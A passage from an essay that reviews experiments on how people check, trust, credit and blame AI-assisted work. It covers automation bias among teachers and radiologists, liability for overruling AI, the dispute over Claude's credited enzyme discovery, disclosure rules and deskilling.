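| Error in the suggested grade | Fair grade | Average distance from it, colleague's grade | Average distance from it, AI's grade |
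|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 |

The AI label increased the distance for harsh grades. It made no detectable difference for lenient ones.

Goulas and colleagues put the increase for harsh grades at 22 per cent, but the averages in the table give a smaller figure:

(1.584 − 1.384) / 1.384 = 14 per cent

The larger figure, 22 per cent, comes from a statistical model. Comparing teachers of the same subject in the same county raises the difference from 0.200 to 0.264 points, or 19 per cent. Adjusting also for characteristics such as age, education and how generously the teacher had marked an earlier exercise raises it to 0.300 points, or 22 per cent. Such adjustments are legitimate in a randomised experiment because they remove differences that chance has left between the groups. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs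 from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, or 8 to 36 per cent, so the unadjusted 14 per cent is well inside it. A safe summary is that the label added between a fifth and a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

The finding about lenient grades is less precise. Its interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades by more than chance would readily explain.

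The list showed which answers were right, so teachers could find the error just by counting them. The experiment therefore tests willingness to correct an obvious error. Teachers were reluctant to correct it even when the grade came from a colleague. They closed a little over half of the three-point gap when a colleague had graded too harshly and a little under half when the AI had, so most of the gap they left was not due to AI.

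The experiment also does not show what happens when a rule adds an AI label to work that would otherwise have no named source, since every teacher saw either a colleague or an AI named as the source. The same team has registered a further trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which some teachers see no suggested grade, some see an AI's and some see an AI's with an explanation. Real marking is also harder than a survey that took a typical teacher about seven minutes. Teachers with forty scripts and a deadline might rely more on the suggested grade, or experienced markers might rely more on their own judgment.

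### A doubtful explanation for the deference

According to Goulas and colleagues, perceived ability and responsibility explain more than half of the effect on harsh grades. On this account, teachers changed harsh grades less because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. Yet on average, the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and lenient grades.

The explanation comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, here the teacher's opinion of the grader. It multiplies two numbers:

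indirect effect = label's effect on the opinion × opinion's link to the distance from the fair grade

The product is 0.218 for ability, or 73 per cent of the total effect of 0.300, and 0.143 for responsibility, or about 47 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the researchers estimated them separately and the opinions overlap.

The product of two numbers is positive only if they have the same sign. If the AI label lowered teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, as the average ratings indicate, the other number must also be negative. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able ended up closer to the fair grade, which is the opposite of deference. If a high opinion did make teachers leave the grade alone, the AI label must have raised their opinion, which contradicts the average ratings. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics could change the sign,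 but random assignment makes a large change unlikely.

The researchers point out that people rated the AI as less able than the colleague, but by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. They suggest that people take severity as a sign of competence. This could explain why an AI's harsh grade fares better than its lenient one, but not why it fares better than a colleague's identical harsh grade, because people still rated the AI as less able in that comparison.

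The order of the questions adds to the doubt, because teachers rated the grader after entering their own grade. A teacher who had just left a proposed 5 unchanged had a reason to think well of whoever proposed it. The researchers therefore call this part of their evidence suggestive.

This doesn't weaken the main result, which rests on the random labels and not on the ratings, but it does affect what a department should do about that result. A label is one way of telling people that AI can be wrong. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, argues in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that telling teachers this isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment goes astray. She made a similar point in an interview reported by Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, saying that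 "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

The university's announcement also describes younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The label's effect was detectable in these groups but not among older, less educated or less technologically confident teachers. But the estimates for some of the compared groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers, so it would be a mistake to choose reviewers by these traits.

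### When the record shows who overruled the AI

Some attribution rules require a record of the AI's output as well as the fact that someone used it. Anyone who opens the file later can see where the reviewer disagreed with the AI. An early pilot suggests that this may discourage disagreement. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They excluded from the analysis one radiologist who had partly seen through the experiment.

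The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the others they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" from what they believed was an AI program, though the researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In one session the experimenters said they would delete the AI's results, and in two they said they would keep them. These are the error rates for the X-rays that the supposed AI got wrong:

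| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, suspicious area outlined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient sent for a scan (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Cancer missed (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

Keeping the result instead of deleting it raised the rate of unnecessary scans from 80.5 to 86.0 per cent, a difference that chance alone would produce about three times in 100. Missed cancers rose by a similar amount, but that increase could easily be due to chance. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so 5.5 points is about two decisions. There appears to be no published replication of this comparison. On its own, the finding justifies testing a record-keeping rule but not dropping one.

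Wrong advice has a much larger effect in the table, and the evidence for it is stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore not enough to prevent automation bias.

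Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its answer is on file. If a radiologist and the AI are both wrong, the file shows an understandable mistake. If she overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong, it shows that she had a warning and ignored it. A simple model shows how this changes her decision. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right, given everything she can see, *L* the cost to her of any wrong decision, and *D* the extra cost of being wrong after overruling the AI on the record:

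Expected cost of overruling = *q* × (*L* + *D*)

Expected cost of accepting = (1 − *q*) × *L*

Overruling is the better choice when *q* < *L* / (2*L* + *D*). With no record, *D* is zero and she should overrule the AI whenever she thinks it more likely wrong than right. If the record doubles the loss from a mistaken override, so that *D* equals *L*, she should overrule only when *q* is below one third, which means she is more than two-thirds sure that the AI is wrong. She will therefore let through some answers that she thinks are probably wrong.

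Almog's freelancers, who expected to be marked down for using the AI, followed it less when others could see their choices. The radiologists may have expected trouble for rejecting it. When others can see their choices, people seem to avoid whichever one they expect to be held against them. Making reviewers accountable is a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but it could make the bias worse if they have to answer only for overriding the AI.

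Radiologists have some reason to expect resistance from patients when they are less worried about a scan than an AI is. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, an online experiment, 47.9 per cent of participants were willing to follow a radiologist who thought a lung scan less worrying than the AI did, compared with about 63 per cent when the two agreed or when there was no AI. Willingness did not fall in this way when the radiologist was more worried than the AI. The extra burden *D* may therefore fall mainly on people who dismiss an AI's warning, which would tend to produce unnecessary scans.

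Deleting the AI's answer is not an easy solution, because patients want it kept. *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* found that every patient surveyed about AI in prostate cancer diagnosis wanted a record of the output, and 110 of 130 wanted it to include all the details. A department could keep the record and add a line for reviewers to explain why they departed from the AI, so that later readers wouldn't assume they had ignored a warning. But writing explanations takes work, and if only overrides require them, reviewers have another reason to agree with the AI.

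### The cost of making a correction

Beck and colleagues tested what happens when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Their participants saw tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these statements themselves and put errors in some. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.

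People who had to type the figure rejected fewer of the AI's answers, both wrong and right, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who didn't have to, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work may have made people wait until they were surer before objecting.

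Whether that is good depends on which mistake does more harm. If the housing reviewer queries a correct figure, the analyst loses ten minutes. If he approves the incorrect finding about rents, a minister may cut the wrong programme. A department in that position should make objecting as easy as possible, and let a reviewer flag a sentence without rewriting it.

Attitudes to AI also predicted performance. Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of the participants about automation and AI a week earlier. The sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Megalokonomou's remark that distrust didn't make teachers more vigilant. Beck compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while Megalokonomou was describing the teachers' average behaviour, given their low average opinion of AI. The more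 sceptical teachers may still have corrected more than their colleagues. Beck's sceptics may also differ from enthusiasts in other ways, so making enthusiasts more sceptical wouldn't necessarily make them better checkers.

Other attempts to sharpen attention had no clear effect. One offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. Another varied the AI's first three answers, which were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. People who had just seen three wrong answers were no better at catching later ones, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the early errors.

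The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82 per cent of typing errors and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions, although those rules were on the screen. Every figure in the experiment carried an AI label, so the results can't show how much the label helped, but they do show that a label can do little for reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake.

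### When nearly everything carries a label

Reviewers might stop noticing a label that they see all day, but there is little direct evidence on this. In Khojah's experiment, the label's effect showed no sign of fading from one file to the next, though the session lasted an hour, and half the files had no label. Beck's participants saw the label on every item and spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have tired of checking the AI, or they may have learned how to read the tables. Neither experiment varied the share of items with a label, and an hour is too short to show much about how reviewers respond to labels after a year in the job.

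As more reports are labelled as AI-assisted, each one gets less extra attention, even if reviewers never tire of the labels, because their time is limited. Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 minutes for 100 reports and always spends twice as long on a labelled report as on an unlabelled one. He would spend about 18 minutes on each labelled report if 10 were labelled, but only 10 minutes if all 100 were.

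| Reports with a label | Minutes for each labelled report | Minutes for each unlabelled report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 95 | 10.3 | 5.1 |

If ten of 100 reports are labelled, each labelled report gets almost twice the ten minutes it would have had without any labelling. If 95 are labelled, each gets only about 15 seconds more than those ten minutes, so the label makes almost no difference to them, even though the reviewer is as conscientious as ever. The five unlabelled reports get half their former time, which is dangerous if some of their authors used AI and didn't say so.

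Graded attribution avoids much of this problem because it helps reviewers choose which parts of a report to check, as well as which reports. Even if every analyst uses a model, a note that nobody has compared chapter two with its sources still distinguishes that chapter from chapter three. The note stops being useful for this once analysts write the same one about every chapter.

### Conditions under which a label helps

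A label is most likely to help a reviewer who doesn't know where to look, like the housing reviewer with his 40 evaluations. He has to see it before he starts, and it has to mark the riskier parts. If the model summarises evaluations more accurately than the analysts do, he will catch fewer errors by checking its summaries first.

A reviewer who looks at the right passage and still misses the error needs something to compare it with and some idea of what usually goes wrong. Tang's result gives modest support for telling reviewers which tool produced the work, provided they know its weaknesses. Khojah's reviewers used the prompt, but for a summary, a link from each claim to the page of the evaluation behind it would probably help more, since the prompt would show only that the analyst had asked for a summary.

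A reviewer who sees the error and lets it pass has a different problem, and the results from Goulas's teachers suggest that an AI label could add to it. He is better served by a rule that lets him object with one click and doesn't treat a mistaken objection as worse than a mistaken approval. The department can find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting a few known errors in reports, some that favor the subsidy and some that count against it, and recording separately which pages he opens, which errors he notes and which remain when he signs off.

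## Who gets the credit and the blame

Suppose nobody catches the mistake about evaluation 17, and a minister extends the housing subsidy because of it. People will ask whose fault it was. If the report had been right, some would have asked how much credit the analyst deserved for work that a model partly did. Her attribution matters to both questions, but experiments suggest that people judge credit and blame by different standards.

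### Less credit, but no less blame

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that generative AI makes credit harder to earn but doesn't change the standard for blame. They called this the credit–blame asymmetry. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the argument as influential. Credit depends largely on effort, skill and creativity, and someone who uses AI usually needs less of each, but carelessness is enough for blame. Similarly, a tourist who takes a cable car to a summit gets none of the credit a climber would, but he is just as much to blame if he kicks a rock onto someone below.

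Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a fictional character called Robin deserved for a blog post. Robin had either written the post by hand with information from the internet, used a standard model such as ChatGPT, or used a personalised model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. Robin then skimmed the post and published it. It turned out to be either useful to many people or full of harmful disinformation.

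The table gives the change in points compared with writing by hand. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2* | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2* | +5.5* | +2.7* |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7* | −3.1* | +2.2* |

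In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with handwriting. Robin received 17.6 more points of credit there with the personalised model than with the standard one, but the difference in blame could be due to chance.

In all three countries with a full comparison, Robin received less credit when using a standard model, by 0.59 to 0.96 standard deviations, a large drop for an experiment of this kind. Blame did not detectably fall anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin more for using either model. The researchers had not predicted the British result and can't explain it, but it fits the worry in *What Makes Creation Human?* that people who use AI end up "losing on both sides".

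Robin skimmed the post in every version of the story, so participants could blame Robin for skimming, whatever the tool. No version had Robin checking every fact. The experiment compares using AI with not using it. Participants always knew whether Robin had used AI, so it doesn't test how disclosing AI use compares with hiding it. Still, an analyst who read these results would conclude that disclosure might reduce her credit if the report succeeds without reducing her blame if it fails. Earp and colleagues warn that this asymmetry could discourage people from acknowledging AI at all.

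Personalised models seem to reduce the loss of credit. Participants explained that the output drew on Robin's own ideas and past work. Earp and colleagues call the credit for using a personalised model statistically indistinguishable from that for writing by hand, but the estimated credit was lower with the model in all three countries. Combining the three estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a shortfall of about 6 points (95 per cent interval 2 to 10). The same calculation gives a shortfall of about 16 points for the standard model, so personalisation probably restores more than half of the lost credit, but not all of it.

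*Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar pattern in two British studies with 774 participants. They all saw the same paintings, but gave the artist more credit if they believed the AI had learned from the artist's own work. A department whose model had learned from the analyst's old reports could add that to its disclosure form. This would be fairer to her but wouldn't help the reviewer, because a model that writes like the analyst can still reverse a finding.

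### Jurors who know what the AI said

The radiologists in the record-keeping pilot may have feared that a file showing the AI's answer would count against them. Michael Bernstein, who led the pilot, later tested how potential jurors react to such a file. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and judged whether the radiologist was legally at fault. Versions of the case differed in whether an AI had also examined the image and, if so, whether it had spotted the problem.

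In the story about a brain bleed, 72.9 per cent of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed, according to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. Somewhat more than half did so when the story contained no AI. An AI that had made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, as the medical podcast Code & Cure points out, so missing the abnormality along with the AI was about as bad for the radiologist as missing it without one.

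These participants saw only a case in which the AI was right, not the scans where the radiologist had sensibly ignored a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that telling them the AI's error rate made them judge less harshly. If 60 of every 100 scans an AI flags are healthy, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is rejecting a warning that is probably wrong. But the decision looks reckless if the file contains only the word "abnormal". An institution that stores an AI's output should therefore store its known error rate on that kind of task in the same file.

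A record of what the human did can matter as much. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a hypothetical case from the earlier experiment. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large in a sample of this size. In both versions, the radiologist reached the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same harm.

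The researchers didn't investigate why, but a second look probably seems diligent. That gives reviewers a reason to choose the procedure that protects them over the one that finds the most errors. The housing reviewer has time to check 12 evaluations once or 6 evaluations twice. If he catches half of the errors at a first reading and half of the remainder at a second, his expected coverage is:

Reading 12 once: 12 × 0.5 = 6

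Reading 6 twice: 6 × 0.75 = 4.5

He would find a quarter fewer errors, but a record of double-checking might look better at an inquiry. A rule that requires people to record their checks should therefore also require them to record how much of the work they checked.

Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. Perceptions of AI and of human liability are also changing quickly, according to Bernstein in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

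### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame after an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did, which protects the system's reputation. John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian.

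The Uber case shows why the idea is hard to apply. American accident investigators found that the car's software hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks, that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, and that the driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged the company. She was at fault, but she may still have borne too much of the blame. Her job was to watch a machine that almost never needs intervention, which people do badly.

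The law adds to this pressure because a court can't collect damages from an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), many mock jurors blamed an AI system for a harm. When the researchers removed the AI from the list of parties who could share the fault, that blame often moved to the AI's user, the victim, or both.

This can matter a great deal where the law has a threshold. In many American states, a victim who bears more than half of the fault receives nothing. Suppose a juror gives the AI 40 per cent of the fault, its user 25 per cent and the victim 35 per cent. If the juror has to leave out the AI and keeps the other two in proportion, the victim's share becomes:

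35 / (25 + 35) = 58 per cent

The victim has done nothing more, but is now over the threshold and loses all compensation. Few participants moved anyone over such a threshold, and those who did often justified it by the facts of the case without mentioning the financial consequences. The researchers suggest joint and several liability for people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would protect victims, but an individual user might have to pay for a failure that was mostly the developer's fault. Holding only careless users liable limits that risk only if courts consider how much checking the user could realistically have done.

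An attribution rule can make a crumple zone worse by warning people without giving them any means of acting on the warning. If the housing report carries the tag "Assisted-by: LLM" and the reviewer signs it after three hours, an inquiry can say that he knew about the AI and approved the report anyway. But he only had time to read 12 of the evaluations, so he could not have caught an error in the other 28. Tech Policy Press' *How shifting responsibility for AI harms undermines democratic accountability* similarly criticizes the notice under ChatGPT's answers, which warns that it can make mistakes, for shifting the burden of checking onto users.

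A fuller record can help the reviewer. If it shows that the department allowed three hours for a ten-hour job, the inquiry has reason to look at whoever set the deadline. The juror experiments offer some support for this, because participants were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong or how carefully the radiologist had worked. But they judged only individual doctors and could not blame a hospital's staffing. Nobody has yet shown that a detailed attribution moves blame from a reviewer to his employer.

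*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* provides an example in its own disclosure of AI use. One AI model reviewed another's output, and then at least one member of the research team revised both and took full responsibility. The disclosure describes the checking in more detail than most do, but it doesn't identify who checked which part, so a reader who found a mistake in the code wouldn't know whom to ask.

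### When the tool gets too much credit

The analyst gives up some of her own credit when she credits an AI, whereas a company that sells the AI has an incentive to credit it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described the contribution of the company's scientists as "only high-level direction".

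The system combines an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The new system's function is still unknown.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave Claude a single brief to find new systems of this type in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. Agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 candidates and filed 19 reports for people to read. One agent noticed repeats "by eye" in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

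People did more after that. Anthropic's announcement limited its scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points to a second phase in the company's technical report, in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". A graded attribution could have given the same information without an argument over the word "autonomously":

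| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the enzyme | Authors of earlier studies |
| Choosing the question and the database | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searching, and noticing the repeats | Claude |
| Reading the reports | Anthropic's scientists |
| Further analysis | Claude, under the scientists' direction |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists |

The case for crediting Claude rests on the third row. Nobody had told the agents to look for repeats, and people admire scientists in large part for deciding that an oddity deserves attention. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Gustavo Sudre of King's College London considered the shift real because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

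Critics object both to calling the finding a discovery and to saying that Claude made it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises the first objection, that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find and the real discovery is working out what they do. By that standard, neither the people nor the AI involved has discovered much yet. The second objection concerns the people behind the search. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Even a short brief from experts like these may contain a good deal of judgment about where to look.

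Another dispute is about who saw the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published, but had shared their work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre first worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. The company replied that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. By October, Recul reports, Mestre was not alleging deliberate copying. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more human knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

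The public evidence doesn't settle who was first, and outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. Scientists normally give priority to whoever publishes first, so Mestre's team might have lost it to a human rival too. But the word "autonomously" makes the loss harder to correct, because a reader who believes that a machine found the pattern alone has no reason to ask whose earlier work it built on. That belief spread quickly. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), an article for *Smithsonian* magazine, states in a subheading that the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own".

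Wording can change how people assign credit and blame even when the facts are the same. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues studied reactions to a case like the AI-generated portrait Christie's sold for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more humanlike divided credit and responsibility differently, and describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how humanlike it seemed. This is a reason to prefer the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" to "Co-authored-by", and a plain list of tasks to either.

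Giving a tool too much credit can also help people avoid blame. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) warns that using the computer as a scapegoat hides the responsibility of the people behind it, and that organisations may claim credit for an AI's successes but accept no liability for its failures. If a department's press release credits "our AI analyst" with a good forecast, its staff will find it easier to blame the same AI for a bad one. Readers can test such a statement by asking whether the institution would use the same words after a failure.

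### Whether people feel less answerable

Other people's judgments of the analyst matter after the report is finished, but her own sense that she will have to answer for it can influence her earlier, while she is deciding whether to open evaluation 17. No experiment appears to have tested whether having to credit an AI strengthens or weakens that sense. Three well-known studies offer analogies, but each leaves out a different part of her situation.

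The closest study on automation bias is *Accountability and automation bias*, which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. Students did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards missed fewer unreported problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those who expected to justify something else, such as their speed, didn't get the same benefit.

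The computer aid wasn't a modern AI, and the students didn't have to credit it, but the result suggests that people become more careful about whatever they expect to justify. If the department asks the analyst only whether she completed the disclosure form, she will probably complete it carefully, but the department has to ask about the summaries to make her check them.

A second study raises the possibility that disclosure makes people less careful. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this conflict, they inflated their advice further, from an average of about $20 to about $24. The guessers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. Their guesses rose from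 about $17 to about $18 and were less accurate.

The researchers suggested two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel that warning the listener entitles her to mislead, which psychologists call moral licensing. An analyst might similarly think that once she has disclosed the AI's help, the reader is responsible for any remaining errors.

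This study did not involve AI, and one important weakness in the analogy is that the advisers made money by misleading people, while the analyst only saves time by not checking. The advisers also couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest. In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they had nothing to disclose. The analyst can similarly compare chapter two with its sources before she fills in the form. A form with a line for unchecked passages might therefore encourage checking, because she would then have none to list. If the form asks only about AI use, checking doesn't change what she has to disclose.

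The third study did involve AI, but not attribution. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About three-quarters were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting, and fewer than one in six were honest when they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

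A vague goal seems to let people benefit from a lie without having to tell it or ask for it. In an office, an analyst might do this by telling the model to "make the strongest case for the subsidy" and not looking closely at how it does so. That instruction would appear on a form that included the main instructions, but not on one that recorded only "AI drafted chapter two." The experiment didn't test whether people would give more honest instructions if they expected others to read them.

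### Answering for the result, whatever the tool did

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports her arguments. This rule applies however she feels about an AI tool and whether or not she mentions using it. In June 2023 a New York judge, Kevin Castel, used the rule to fine the two lawyers who had filed ChatGPT's invented cases, and their firm, $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing "inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers were at fault because they submitted the cases without checking them and then stood by them after the court had asked questions.

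Responsibility for AI errors can fall on someone who never used the AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a solicitor who had relied on legal research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court held the solicitor responsible for checking them and referred him to his profession's regulator. A rule requiring people to credit AI help might have missed him, because he could have truthfully said that he hadn't used AI.

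These sanctions haven't ended the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about invented AI citations, had recorded several hundred by the end of 2025. The count doesn't establish whether the sanctions deter anyone, because over the same period more lawyers were using AI and judges were getting better at spotting fake cases. But it does show that many lawyers sign filings without checking them, even when they risk a fine and public embarrassment. The same carelessness would weaken a disclosure rule for these lawyers.

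The courts' rule is fair because lawyers control what they sign. Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who can't find it can delete the citation. The housing reviewer doesn't have that control, because he has neither the time to check all 40 evaluations nor the authority to postpone the report. If the department wants to copy the courts, it should let him sign for the 12 evaluations he has checked and have the manager who set the three-hour limit sign for the other 28. Castel fined the firm as well as the two lawyers, and an employer that decides how much checking to pay for should likewise share the consequences.

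## Whether attribution protects skill

An analyst could credit her AI model every time she used it for a year and still get worse at reading evaluations. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to credit AI and later tested what they could do without it. The evidence that attribution protects skill is therefore indirect, and comes from studies of how AI help affects ability and of what makes people use AI differently.

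The closest study, *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025), compared two sections of a university course on antitrust economics with the same instructor, assignments and handwritten exams. The 29 students in one section could use AI for assignments but had to mark what it generated, for example with a coloured font or quotation marks. The 28 in the other weren't allowed to use it. The AI section scored about five points higher on the first midterm, but the gap shrank to under two points after adjustment for earlier grades and other characteristics. The second midterm showed no effect.

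This comparison is weak evidence about attribution. The students who had to credit AI were also allowed to use it and got half a lecture on using it well, so harm from the tool and a benefit from the rule could have cancelled out. A third section, free to use AI without crediting it, would have separated these effects. The instructor also chose which section got AI, and the classes were so small that the margin of error was about five points either way.

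### Losing a skill or never acquiring it

An analyst who has read evaluations for ten years can lose that skill by leaving the work to an AI model, and a graduate who has used the model since his first day at work may never acquire it. The department can check whether the analyst has got worse by comparing her with her own earlier performance. The graduate has no such baseline, so the department has to compare him with people who learned without the model. If a rule makes both of them use the model less, the analyst can rely on what she already knows, but the graduate will need someone to teach him.

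The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it only on some days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, the figure was 22.4 per cent, a fall of six points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

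The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the later patients, lower than their earlier unaided rate, though that difference could be chance. A change in the patients would explain both falls. However, the fall in the unaided rate remained after adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI.

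A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
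|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

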